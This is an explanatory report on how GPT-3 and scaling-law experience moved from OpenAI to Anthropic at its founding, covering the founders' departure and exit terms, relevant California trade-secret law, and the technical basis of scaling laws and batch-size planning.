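# How experience from GPT-3 and the scaling-laws research moved from OpenAI to Anthropic

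## What the GPT-3 team knew, and how much of it was public

The founders of Anthropic, the American AI company that develops the Claude models, left OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in late 2020 and early 2021. Economists call a company started this way a spin-out. Several of the founders had led the work on GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI described in May 2020. Members of the group had also worked on scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data or training compute, and on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people prefer. By March 2024 Anthropic had released Claude 3 Opus, a rival to OpenAI's best model. How much the founders' knowledge sped up this progress depends on what they knew and how much of it was public.

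### GPT-3 in outline

A language model is a program that predicts text by assigning a probability to each token that might come next in a passage. A token is often a word or part of one. The model calculates these probabilities using adjustable numbers called parameters, and its size is usually measured by how many it has. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, up from 1.5 billion in its predecessor, GPT-2.

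Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model predicts each next token in a huge body of text, and after every batch the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. Brown, Mann and colleagues trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, as they reported in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). At their average of about 0.7 words per token, that is about 210 billion words, most from web pages and the rest from English Wikipedia and two collections of books.

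Training compute is the total arithmetic all this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Brown and colleagues estimate it with a simple product. For every token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice as much again, which brings the figure to 6. So:

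6 × 174.6 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens ≈ 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP

The estimate leaves out attention, the step that relates tokens to one another, which typically accounts for less than 10% of the total. A machine doing a million billion operations a second would need 3,640 days, or about ten years, to finish the computation. OpenAI spread the work over many graphics processors (GPUs) in a cluster that Microsoft provided.

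The result that mattered in 2020 was few-shot learning. Until then, getting a language model to do a new task well usually meant training it further on thousands of labelled examples, and sometimes hundreds of thousands. With GPT-3, a user could put a handful of examples into the text the model was about to continue, and it would often pick up the task with no change to its parameters. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it scored 64.3% with no examples and 71.2% with several, against 50.1% for an 11-billion-parameter Google model that had received extra training on such questions. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) singled out this behaviour as something mostly absent in GPT-2, while noting that specially trained models still won on some tests. (The AI Index was not entirely an outside judge. Jack Clark, one of the GPT-3 paper's 31 authors, was affiliated with it.)

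GPT-3 failed to reverse the letters of a word, and it did little better than chance at telling whether one sentence implied another. In late 2026, leading models can often finish a full day's programming work, so this report treats GPT-3 as history.

### Tacit and codified knowledge

Codified knowledge is set down in papers, code or documents that a stranger can use. Tacit knowledge is skill and judgement that people have not fully written down, and that others usually learn by working with them. The scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who introduced the idea of tacit knowledge, thought that all knowledge had a tacit part, since even a formula or a map can't be read without understanding.

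The term has since come to be used more loosely. Kimble, in *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge*, points out that writers apply it both to knowledge nobody could put into words and to knowledge someone could write down with some difficulty. Cowan, David and Foray (2000), in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, examined the notion as sceptical economists and thought it had become "unproductively amorphous". They have a point, and it applies to OpenAI. An engineer's trick for keeping a training run stable may be unwritten only because nobody took the time to write it down. Or someone may have recorded it in an internal document, in which case it is codified but secret. Outsiders would have difficulty telling a trade secret from a skill that can't be described.

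The standard evidence that the skill is real comes from a study of the TEA laser, a carbon dioxide gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory announced the laser in early 1970, and other laboratories set about building their own. For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) interviewed people at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and at the North American laboratories they had learned from. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one. Four of the twelve transfers of knowledge he mapped involved someone moving for a longer stay. Two attempts failed where the teacher knew all the particulars but had never built the device.

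In an interview with Physics Today (2021), Collins explained that the wire from a large capacitor to the top electrode had to be short, or its inductance (its resistance to a sudden change of current) would stop the laser working. Visitors to a working laboratory saw the capacitor held up close to the electrode on a metal frame. Anyone working from a circuit diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long. Missing knowledge could also make the job look harder than it was. One laboratory gave up on machining electrodes to a demanding mathematical profile. Another filed them roughly to shape and a third used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success.

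Scientists left some information out of the papers on purpose. Collins found that the early articles served mainly to claim priority, and one scientist told him that he always told the truth, "but not the whole truth". In 2021 Collins remembered the journals as containing very good information, a more favourable view than the one he gave in 1974. Because the study does not separate deliberate omission from missing tacit knowledge, it does not show how many laboratories would have succeeded with a completely candid manual. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) has the same ambiguity, and its title names both tacit knowledge and trust. It describes Russian measurements of sapphire that Western groups managed to repeat only after about twenty years, and attributes at least some of the delay to missing tacit knowledge.

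The laser is a limited analogy for training a language model. Collins wrote that building a laser, with equipment that cost between £500 and £2,000, was not "Big Science", whereas GPT-3 was. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, estimates that computing for the final training run cost about $12 million, or about $49 million with experiments and failed attempts included (range $15 million to $130 million). A laboratory that did not build GPT-3 may simply have lacked the money.

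A complete program also contains every instruction that the machine will carry out, whereas no drawing of a laser gives the length of every wire. A stranger who had OpenAI's code would therefore start much further along than a physicist with a circuit diagram. But it is harder to tell whether a training run has worked than whether a laser has. A working laser can make a wall smoke, while a faulty training run will often still produce a model, only a poorer one, and the fault may go unnoticed for weeks. Collins himself warned that he had picked an untypical case, a new experimental field that suited his argument. The safest conclusion from his work is that written accounts can leave out something essential without their authors knowing it, but this doesn't establish how much the GPT-3 paper left out.

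### Four kinds of knowledge

The GPT-3 team's knowledge consisted of published findings, unpublished results and documents, code that belonged to OpenAI, and personal skill and judgement.

The published findings were unusually detailed. Brown and colleagues listed the number of layers, the batch size and the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters) for eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. They described how they filtered 45 terabytes of web text down to 570 gigabytes, and gave the training algorithm's settings, including the 375 million tokens over which they raised the learning rate at the start. They also showed that the model's error kept falling almost exactly as the earlier scaling laws had predicted, over a further hundredfold increase in compute. Patents aside, any competitor could lawfully use all of this, and Anthropic's founders had no special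 claim to it.

Unpublished results are harder to identify, but Dario Amodei, who led the GPT-3 research and is now Anthropic's chief executive, has described one. In *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023), a conversation on a venture capital firm's website, he recalled being surprised that GPT-3 could write simple Python programs. When the team looked through the text it had scraped, perhaps 0.1% to 1% of it was Python. He concluded that a model trained on far more code would do far better, and that this was "just a matter of time". Outsiders knew within months that GPT-3 could write code. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021), which summarised an October 2020 workshop, included code generation among the model's capabilities. But Brown and colleagues' breakdown of the training data doesn't show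 the proportion of Python, because it has no line for code. They describe the two book collections, which supplied about 16% of the training mix, only as "internet-based".

Memos and datasets plainly had to stay at OpenAI, but it is less clear whether Amodei could lawfully use a figure he remembered at a new company. Trade-secret law protects confidential information that gives a firm an advantage, and it can cover what a person remembers as well as what they copy. In practice, nobody can forget that a little code helped a lot. Such knowledge also loses value over time. Rethink Priorities guesses that if OpenAI had published nothing, another developer would have discovered either GPT-3's capabilities or the scaling laws behind them in about six months, with a range of one to eighteen months.

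Among other contributions, Brown and colleagues credit Prafulla Dhariwal with an early version of the codebase and with memory savings for training with half-precision numbers (which take 16 bits each instead of 32). They credit Scott Gray with a set of fast GPU kernels, the small routines that do the heavy arithmetic on each processor. An employee could have copied all this code in minutes but could not lawfully have taken it, because code that employees write at work normally belongs to the employer. The same goes for GPT-3's trained parameters. The founders would have to write the code again, but they would know which parts had mattered and which had been a waste of time, and that knowledge counts as skill.

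Skill and judgement move most freely from one company to another. A court can stop engineers from handing over a secret design, but not from using the skill they gained at a former employer, and California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, generally refuses to enforce promises not to work for a competitor. Dividing GPT-3 among its processors took this kind of skill. The model was too big for the memory of any one processor, and Brown and colleagues write that they split it by depth and by width to reduce the traffic between machines, and chose its exact dimensions for efficiency and an even load. Their few sentences on the subject explain what they did, but not how they found a good division, how many bad ones they tried first, or how to recognize a bad one when it is running. Rethink Priorities estimates that the core team for a model like GPT-3 needs at least two years of collective experience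 in training models with billions of parameters, including practice in debugging them at that scale.

Tom Brown, the GPT-3 paper's first author and later a founder of Anthropic, said in August 2020 that before the training run he had given perhaps a 60% chance that the scaling curve would hold; the physicists who had fitted the curve were more confident (*First Public Talk on GPT-3 by Tom Brown* (2020)). Afterwards anyone could read that it had held, but people who had already relied on it successfully may have been readier to rely on it again for the next hundredfold increase.

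No one person had all of this knowledge. Brown told his audience that almost the whole of OpenAI had worked on GPT-3, and a participant in the October 2020 workshop compared training at that scale to a particle accelerator experiment, with different specialists for the infrastructure, the algorithms and the testing. People who leave together can keep more of such a skill than the same people hired one by one, but only the parts that they had. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) reports in its literature review that, in other industries, firms learn by hiring engineers from better-informed rivals, and that restrictions on changing jobs hinder this. The studies it reviews make it plausible that Anthropic gained something from its founders' past, but they don't show how much.

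### The comparison that matters

The founders needed money like anyone else. Anjney Midha, the investor in the 2023 conversation, remembers Amodei telling him that the company would need about $500 million to get started. Rethink Priorities ranks access to compute as the main obstacle to building a model like GPT-3, with expertise second. The founders are therefore best compared with an outsider who had the same money and had read everything in print, since comparing them with someone without funds would show little about what their experience added.

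Such a reader would not have started far behind. Tamkin and colleagues record that participants in the October 2020 workshop thought a leading developer might have only six to nine months before others reproduced its results. Researchers at different laboratories also talked to each other. Brown thanked two researchers behind T5, a rival Google model, for helping him by email while he looked for ways to improve GPT-3. However, Rethink Priorities estimates that OpenAI held the GPT-3 paper back for about four months, during which only insiders could act on it.

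Explaining how Anthropic hires, Amodei told Midha that in a young and fast-moving field, a lot of prior knowledge "can be a disadvantage". Four of the company's first seven founders had trained as physicists, but some of those four, including Amodei, had just spent a good part of their working lives on GPT-3. What could this group do in 2021 that a well-funded reader of the papers could not?

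## Who left OpenAI, and what the exit terms let them take

Near the end of a company-wide video meeting in December 2020, Dario Amodei told OpenAI's staff that he and six other leaders were resigning to start an AI organisation focused on safety. OpenAI then removed all seven from the call, cancelled their email and chat accounts, and locked their laptops remotely. The journalist Kevin Roose, who interviewed more than 150 people for his book *The AGI Chronicles*, described the scene in The Atlantic in September 2026. Long Yue (龙) retold his account for a Chinese financial news site in *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*. Any advantage the seven had over a well-funded reader of the papers had to come from their memory, the documents OpenAI let them keep, and any colleagues who followed them.

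### The leavers

Amodei was OpenAI's vice president of research. His sister Daniela had led the language-model project with the researcher Alec Radford. Tom Brown was the first author of the GPT-3 paper, and Jack Clark was in charge of policy. Jared Kaplan, a physics professor, and Sam McCandlish, another physicist, had worked on the scaling laws. Christopher Olah studied what happens inside neural networks, a field called interpretability. Palazzolo's organisation chart *Anthropic*, from the news site The Information, gives 2020 as the year all seven left.

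Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing an American company makes before selling shares to the public, gives 50.1% of the shareholders' votes on most matters to a company that these seven co-founders, including the two Amodeis, will own. Ben Mann, the GPT-3 paper's second author, isn't one of the seven. Dina (2026) reports in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that a footnote in the filing describes him as "often referred to as a co-founder" and as part of the company since its founding in January 2021. An Anthropic spokesperson said it was still fair to call him a co-founder. Whatever his title, he belongs in any count of the people who brought GPT-3 experience to Anthropic.

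Journalists have given larger numbers. In a Wall Street Journal report that the Greek newspaper To Vima republished in 2026, Keach Hagey and Berber Jin write that the Amodeis and "nearly a dozen other employees" left, about 13 people in all. Other press accounts say 14. These figures are compatible with a count of seven founders, because seven people announced their resignations in December and others followed over the next few weeks.

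Twelve of the 13 or 14 are easy to name. Besides the seven founders and Mann, they are Amanda Askell, a philosopher who had helped run the human evaluations of GPT-3; Tom Henighan, who had worked on the scaling laws; Danny Hernandez, who had measured how fast the compute used in AI was growing; and Nicholas Joseph, an engineer. Counts differ on the last one or two. Catherine Olsson, for example, joined Anthropic in 2021 and had once worked at OpenAI, but she had left for other jobs well before the split.

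Some people left OpenAI at about the same time but didn't join Anthropic. Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF for modern neural networks, left in January 2021 and founded his own research organisation. Others joined Anthropic much later, such as Jan Leike, who came from OpenAI in 2024. The experience of these two groups therefore doesn't explain what Anthropic could do in 2021.

### How much of the team moved

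Author lists give a rough measure of how much of the experience moved. The GPT-3 paper has 31 authors, eight of whom were at Anthropic in 2021: Dario Amodei, Askell, Brown, Clark, Henighan, Kaplan, Mann and McCandlish. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Anthropic's first research paper, from December 2021, lists all eight among its 22 authors. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which OpenAI published in January 2020, has ten authors, five of whom moved to Anthropic: Kaplan, McCandlish, Henighan, Brown and Amodei.

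About a quarter of the GPT-3 authors and half of the scaling-law authors moved to Anthropic. This counts every author equally, but the GPT-3 paper ends with a list of who did what, which allows a more detailed count.

| Work on GPT-3 | People credited | At Anthropic in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the gains from a larger model | 2 | 2 (Kaplan, McCandlish) |
| Pretraining experiments | 4 | 3 (Amodei, Brown, Mann) |
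| Building the large models, the training infrastructure and the method of splitting a model between processors | 7 | 3 (Amodei, Brown, Mann) |
| Collecting and filtering the training data | 2 | 1 (Mann) |
| Human evaluations | 2 | 1 (Askell) |
| Making the computing clusters run the largest models efficiently | 6 | 0 |
| Writing fast GPU kernels | 1 | 0 |

The people who decided how big the model should be went to Anthropic, as did most of those who ran the pretraining experiments. The people the paper credits with tuning the clusters did not, and neither did the person who wrote the kernels. Anthropic therefore started with considerable knowledge of what to train and how to tell whether it was working, but less of how to use the hardware efficiently.

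The credits are an imperfect guide, because the authors wrote them about themselves and the credits don't show how many months anyone spent on a task. Brown may well have learned a lot about clusters from the six people who looked after them, since he depended on their work every day. Even so, the claim that "the GPT-3 team" founded Anthropic describes the team's research leadership much better than its infrastructure staff.

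Most of the other 23 authors stayed at OpenAI, at least for a time. Rewon Child, who had worked on an early method for splitting the model between processors, went to Google. Radford was probably the most important of those who stayed. According to Hagey and Jin, he laid the groundwork for the whole GPT series. Brown and colleagues credit him with first demonstrating few-shot learning in language models, and he had shared the work on the training data with Mann.

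Scott Gray, who wrote the GPU kernels, also stayed. So did Prafulla Dhariwal, who had written the early version of the codebase, and Nick Ryder, the fourth of the people who ran the pretraining experiments. OpenAI's 2023 credits for GPT-4 list Ryder as the lead for architecture and data, and Christopher Berner, one of the six cluster engineers, as the lead for supercomputing.

OpenAI thus kept somebody who knew each part of the work, even though it lost people. In 2021, two companies had first-hand experience of about half of the tasks in the table, where previously only one had.

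### Why they left

The founders have mostly said they left over safety. In the interview *Anthropic’s Benjamin Mann* (2025), Mann said of OpenAI, "We felt like safety wasn't the top priority there." Roose reports that before Amodei resigned, he asked for his safety team to have the power to block new products, and OpenAI refused. Amodei also distrusted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and believed Altman had misled him about a clause he wanted in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its main investor. Altman doesn't remember the dispute, according to *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026), a second Chinese retelling of Roose's article, by QbitAI (量子位).

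OpenAI's public account in December 2020 was friendlier and less detailed. The company thanked Amodei and said that he and a handful of colleagues were planning a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research. Some people at OpenAI have been harsher in private, telling Roose that the Amodeis wanted power too and tended to disguise their ambition with moral language.

Hagey and Jin, who spoke to current and former employees of both companies, describe disputes over power and credit as well as safety. In their account, Amodei felt that Altman played down his role in GPT-2 and GPT-3. When Altman came to his house to ask him to stay, Amodei demanded to report directly to the board and said he could not work with Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. A veto over products and a direct line to the board are different demands, but the same person could easily have made both.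 Disputes about safety and about who should be in charge of it are hard to separate, and the people involved may not have separated them either.

The quarrel helps explain who left. In 2019, when Amodei was thinking of moving to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, Kaplan suggested starting a company. The group that formed over the following year trusted the Amodeis and agreed with them about risk. Someone hiring only to build the next GPT-3 would also have wanted Gray and at least a couple of the cluster engineers. Radford had already been caught up in the feud. Hagey and Jin report that Amodei once told a staff meeting that Radford did not want to work with Brockman, and that Radford was mortified that Amodei had used his preferences this way.

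### The terms

During the talks with Altman, the seven had a private chat channel called BATNA, short for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement." There they discussed which researchers to take, where to find money and how many GPUs they would need, according to QbitAI. They were already using their experience to plan for GPUs, since someone who had never trained a large model would have had trouble estimating the number. Once it was clear that Altman would not meet Amodei's conditions, the group hired lawyers to negotiate what the participants called the divorce. Daniela Amodei led the negotiations for the departing group.

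As Long gives Roose's account, the two sides agreed on four things:

- For a few weeks, the leavers could recruit the OpenAI employees they wanted.
- In return, they would not poach anyone for a year afterwards.
- They could take some internal research documents with them.
- Neither side would disparage the other in public.

The agreement is not public, and the evidence for these terms is uneven. QbitAI also reports the recruiting window and the year without poaching, but mentions the documents and the ban on disparagement only as subjects the two sides discussed. Permission to take documents is therefore the least certain of the four terms, and the one that bears most directly on what Anthropic knew and its competitors did not.

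Five of the seven people who resigned on the December call were GPT-3 authors. If the others who left came through the recruiting window, it brought in about six people, including Mann, Askell and Henighan, and raised the number of GPT-3 authors from five to eight. It added only Henighan to the four scaling-law authors who were already leaving. Some of those who came through the window had probably already decided to leave and would have done so without it.

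The exit terms helped the founders because colleagues who had worked together could leave together. Mann and Brown, for example, had run pretraining experiments together and already knew how the other worked. The restriction that followed would have lasted until about the beginning of 2022. QbitAI describes it as covering active recruiting, so an OpenAI employee who applied to Anthropic unprompted may have been free to join.

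Nobody outside the two companies knows which documents the founders took, and they could have been anything from unimportant to very important. At the low end, they might have been drafts of papers that were about to appear. OpenAI researchers were finishing such work at the time. *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, by Hernandez, Kaplan, Henighan and McCandlish, came out in February 2021 and made its results public, so having a draft a few weeks early would have been worth little.

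At the other end, they might have been records of training runs. A log of which settings had made a large model unstable, and what the team did about it, would have saved a new company a lot of computing time. This knowledge was written down but secret, so an outsider couldn't have got it by reading published work or hiring a clever physicist. The long memos Amodei was known for fall somewhere in between. His 26-page internal essay from 2017, *Big Blob of Compute*, argued that machine intelligence was essentially a matter of scale. Its main idea was easy to remember and by 2021 was no secret, so having the text would have added little.

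There is no report that the terms covered code, trained models or datasets. Long writes that the founders had no computers, GPUs or data when they held their own first video call, a few hours after the lockout. Locking the laptops doesn't rule out earlier copying. But the founders had just spent weeks negotiating through lawyers over what they could take, and they had a great deal to lose by taking anything else.

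The ban on disparagement also limits what the public can learn about the split. An Anthropic founder who thinks OpenAI's methods were poor, or an OpenAI manager who thinks Anthropic was built on borrowed work, has a contractual reason not to say so in public. Much of what is known comes from people who spoke to reporters privately years later, when both companies were preparing to sell shares and competing for the same customers.

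### What California law allows

OpenAI could not simply have forbidden the group to compete. Section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code voids any contract that restrains a person from engaging in a lawful profession, trade or business, with exceptions mainly for people who sell a business or leave a partnership. In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), the California Supreme Court refused to add an exception for narrow or reasonable restraints.

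Employees may plan a competing business while they still have their jobs, but recruiting colleagues was riskier because managers owe their employer loyalty until they leave. In *Bancroft-Whitney v. Glen* (1966), the same court held the president of a publishing company liable for secretly helping a competitor hire away his staff. Amodei was a vice president, and his group had been using a channel that OpenAI's management didn't know about to discuss which colleagues to take with them. It is uncertain whether a court would have found a breach of duty, and the founders did not have to test the question because OpenAI gave them written permission to recruit.

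The legal status of the one-year no-poaching promise is less clear. In *AMN Healthcare v. Aya* (2018), a California appeal court struck down a promise by employees not to recruit their former colleagues. But in *Ixchel v. Biogen* (2020), the California Supreme Court said that courts should judge restraints between businesses more leniently, by weighing their overall effect on competition. A one-year promise made in exchange for a recruiting window might have passed that test. OpenAI would have had good reason to want such a promise, since the law otherwise gave it little protection against losing more of the team.

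California's Civil Code separately protects trade secrets, such as OpenAI's code, as long as the owner makes reasonable efforts to keep them secret. In August 2020, four months before the December meeting, a federal judge in San Francisco sentenced Anthony Levandowski, a former Google engineer, to 18 months in prison for stealing a confidential file on self-driving cars. (President Trump pardoned him the following January.) A lawyer advising the founders would probably have known the case.

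Trade secrets are not always easy to distinguish from skill. Under the commentary to the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model law on which California based its own, protected information can include the results of expensive research proving that a process won't work. A list of failed training settings could qualify, but the same knowledge looks like experience when an engineer just has a feeling that a certain setting is a bad idea.

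California law makes it hard for a former employer to act on the second case. Courts in some other states will stop a person from taking a similar job if they could hardly avoid using the old employer's secrets there. A California appeal court rejected that argument in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002). An employer in the state must show that someone has misused a secret or is threatening to. Misuse of a remembered number, such as the small share of Python in GPT-3's training data, is hard to show because an outsider couldn't tell its use from a sensible guess.

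Documents are much easier to trace, so the reported permission mattered. An owner who agrees to release information generally cannot complain later that someone took it. The agreement therefore removed a legal risk from anything Anthropic built with the documents it covered.

Without such an agreement, hiring from a competitor can lead to a lawsuit. In September 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco, accusing it of hiring xAI employees to obtain trade secrets, including source code for Grok models and methods for building data centres quickly. According to the complaint, some of these employees had copied confidential material before they left. OpenAI denied the accusations.

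In February 2026, Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's complaint against OpenAI but allowed xAI to file an amended one. She found that xAI had described what its former employees did but had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI encouraged the copying or used what they took. An employer is not liable merely for hiring someone who misbehaved elsewhere.

Anthropic could not have relied on that distinction. The people leaving OpenAI were about to run the new company, so they could not credibly have argued that Anthropic did not know what its founders had on their hard drives. They therefore had a stronger reason than an ordinary employee changing jobs to get OpenAI's consent for any document they wanted to take.

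## Scaling laws as a method for planning training runs

The people who left OpenAI knew a method for deciding how to spend a training budget, whatever documents they kept. Developers rarely train a model the size of GPT-3 twice. When Brown and colleagues found that a software bug had left some test questions in GPT-3's training data, they didn't retrain the model because it would have cost too much. A developer therefore has to choose the model size, the amount of text and the batch size before the main run begins. Scaling laws let the developer work these out from small models, which cost very little to train.

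*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) described the method four months before the GPT-3 paper came out. A team trains many small models, fits a formula to their errors, extends it to the planned compute budget, and chooses the settings that should give the lowest error.

### Fitting a line to small models

This error is called the loss. To measure it, researchers run the model on text it did not see in training and record the probability it gives to each correct next token. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. It is about 2.3 if the model gives every correct token a probability of 0.1, and zero if it gives every correct token a probability of 1.

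Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of text. The text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and approved of. They also varied the models' shape and found that it had little effect on the loss. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a 48-layer model of similar size. This saved later teams from having to search for the ideal shape at every size.

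The team then plotted the losses on a graph where each step along either axis multiplies a quantity by ten. The points fell close to straight lines. A straight line on such a graph is a power law, which means that multiplying the model's size by some factor always multiplies the loss by the same factor. To get a clean line, Kaplan and colleagues had to leave out the embedding parameters, a table that turns each token into a list of numbers. (This way of counting later caused trouble.)

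They fitted one formula for each thing that can hold a model back:

| What limits the model | Loss | Effect of ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | 16% lower |
| Tokens of text, D | (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | 20% lower |
| Training compute, C, in petaflop/s-days | (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 | 11% lower |

A petaflop/s-day is the amount of computation a machine does in one day at a million billion operations per second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The 16% in the first row comes from 10^−0.076, which is about 0.84. Returns diminish quickly. Halving the loss by increasing model size alone would require about 9,000 times as many parameters.

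The first formula gives a loss of 2.30 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the largest in the study, and 1.60 for one with 175 billion. The larger model would give the correct token roughly a one in five chance, compared with one in ten for the smaller model. The formula assumes unlimited text and training that continues until the model stops improving, but GPT-3 was trained under neither condition. The compute formula, which accounts for a limited budget, gives about 1.8 for GPT-3.

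Kaplan and colleagues admitted that they had no solid theory of why the lines were straight, and so no good way to tell where they would bend. They had also found that two of their formulas contradicted each other. If a developer divided up compute as they advised, the compute formula would eventually give a lower loss than the data formula allowed for that amount of text. They estimated that this would happen at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, give or take an order of magnitude, and described that point as many orders of magnitude away. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, so within months OpenAI was working at a scale where the formulas might already have failed.

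### Dividing up the compute

Training a model takes about 6ND FLOP, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For GPT-3, this gives an estimate of 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. If the compute budget is fixed, a larger model must therefore be trained on less text. Kaplan and colleagues compared models of different sizes at the same compute, C, and found that the best model size grew as C^0.73, which left the amount of text to grow as C^0.27. By these exponents, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text.

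This seems to conflict with the table above, where ten times the text helps more than ten times the parameters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, discusses the apparent contradiction. A larger model learns more from each token, so it needs fewer tokens to reach a given loss. Kaplan and colleagues therefore advised stopping training early, when a model's loss was still about 10% above the level it would eventually reach. They calculated that this took 65% less compute than training a smaller model to within 2% of its eventual loss.

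OpenAI did not follow the rule exactly. For GPT-3's compute, the published fit gives a best size of roughly 300 to 500 billion parameters, about two or three times the size of the model OpenAI built. However, the paper estimates that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss. A smaller model also takes less compute to use after training.

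The batch size decides how many processors can usefully work at once. After each batch, the training software estimates the gradient, the list of small changes to the parameters that would reduce the loss fastest. A small batch gives a noisy estimate, while a huge one spends computation on accuracy that the update doesn't need. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, showed how to find the point between the two by measuring what they called the gradient noise scale. In its simple form it is:

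noise scale = tr(Σ) / |G|²

Here G is the true gradient and |G|² its squared length. The term tr(Σ) adds up, over all the parameters, how much the gradient varies from one training example to another. The progress from one update is then:

progress = greatest possible progress / (1 + noise scale / batch size)

If the batch size is a tenth of the noise scale, an update makes 9% of the greatest possible progress, and doubling the batch nearly doubles that. If the batch size is ten times the noise scale, an update makes 91%, and doubling the batch adds only about 4 points. When the batch size equals the noise scale, training takes twice the minimum number of updates and twice the minimum number of examples, which is usually a reasonable compromise between training time and compute.

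Researchers had found good batch sizes by trial and error, and in some fields had for years used batches that were much too small. McCandlish and colleagues tested their measure, the noise scale, on eight tasks, from recognising handwritten digits to playing the video game Dota 2, and it predicted the largest useful batch to within about a factor of ten. The noise scale rises as the loss falls, so better models can use larger batches.

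Brown and colleagues measured the gradient noise scale while training GPT-3 and chose batches of 3.2 million tokens for the largest model, against half a million for the smallest. The largest model therefore needed about 94,000 updates, instead of the 600,000 it would have needed at the smaller batch size. Each update can start only after the previous one finishes, so adding processors could not have made up the difference. The three researchers who wrote the noise-scale paper all later co-founded Anthropic.

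### Anthropic's first series of models

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, used a set of models that Anthropic had built in the way Kaplan and colleagues recommended. It had seven sizes, each roughly four times the last: 13 million, 42 million, 197 million, 810 million, 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. All seven had the same proportions of width to depth, which Askell and colleagues took from the scaling-law paper, and the company trained each of them on 400 billion tokens. For the largest, the compute comes to:

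6 × 52 billion × 400 billion ≈ 1.25 × 10²³ FLOP

This is about 40% of GPT-3's total, and Anthropic was less than a year old at the time. The five smallest models together used about 8% as much compute as the largest, so Anthropic could see a trend over a 200-fold range of sizes before committing most of the compute. It later used the same models for its first experiments with human feedback.

Askell and colleagues wrote that they trained the models in a "substantially similar manner to GPT-3", but there were differences. Python code made up a tenth of the training text, compared with at most 1% for GPT-3 as Amodei remembered it, so Anthropic's first data mix reflected his conclusion about the value of code. The models could also read 8,192 tokens at a time, four times as many as GPT-3. Sam McCandlish led the pretraining, often with Jared Kaplan. The two had led the scaling-law research and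 were now using it to train the predecessors of a product line.

Anthropic also explained the uses of scaling laws in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez et al., 2022). The paper describes them as a change from "artisanal trial-and-error" to something closer to engineering, in which developers can estimate in advance the resources needed to reach a given loss. An appendix lists five uses, including estimating the best loss for a given budget and checking whether a new technique still helps in large models. If the technique helps no more than making the model 10% larger would, it may be simpler to train the larger model.

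Scaling laws can also help with debugging. If a large model is doing no better than a small one, something is probably wrong, and the usual causes are rounding errors, bad data, overfitting or faulty hardware. A scaling law can reveal a faulty run that might otherwise go unnoticed for weeks, but only if researchers have already trained a clean series of small models on the same data.

The scaling law predicts average loss, but particular abilities can appear suddenly as models grow. Ganguli and colleagues pointed out that GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter model got 8% right, and the full model 80%. Nobody would have guessed the last figure from the small models alone. A developer can therefore know quite well what loss a given budget will produce and still not know what the model will be able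 to do.

### Repeated data

In May 2022 Anthropic used the method to examine a decision that its founders had made at OpenAI. GPT-3's trainers had deliberately repeated some of its best training text. They trained it on Wikipedia 3.4 times over and on one collection of web pages 2.9 times over, but on less than half of the main web scrape. Brown and colleagues accepted "a small amount of overfitting" in return for better text.

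Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, measured how much such repetition harms performance. They trained models on 100 billion tokens each. In the main experiments, 90% of the tokens appeared only once and 10% came from a small sample that was repeated. A few repeats did little harm, as did a huge number of repeats of a tiny sample, but the damage was severe in between. When the team repeated 0.1% of the data 100 times, the performance of a model with 800 million parameters fell to about that of one with 400 million.

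In their explanation, an 800-million-parameter model normally has a loss of about 2.0, and a 400-million-parameter model about 2.2. If the larger model memorises the repeated tenth of the data perfectly, its loss there is zero. If memorising uses half of its capacity, its loss on the rest of the data rises to 2.2. Its average loss is then 0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98, slightly better than 2.0. Because training lowers the average loss, it favours memorising even though the model gets worse at new text.

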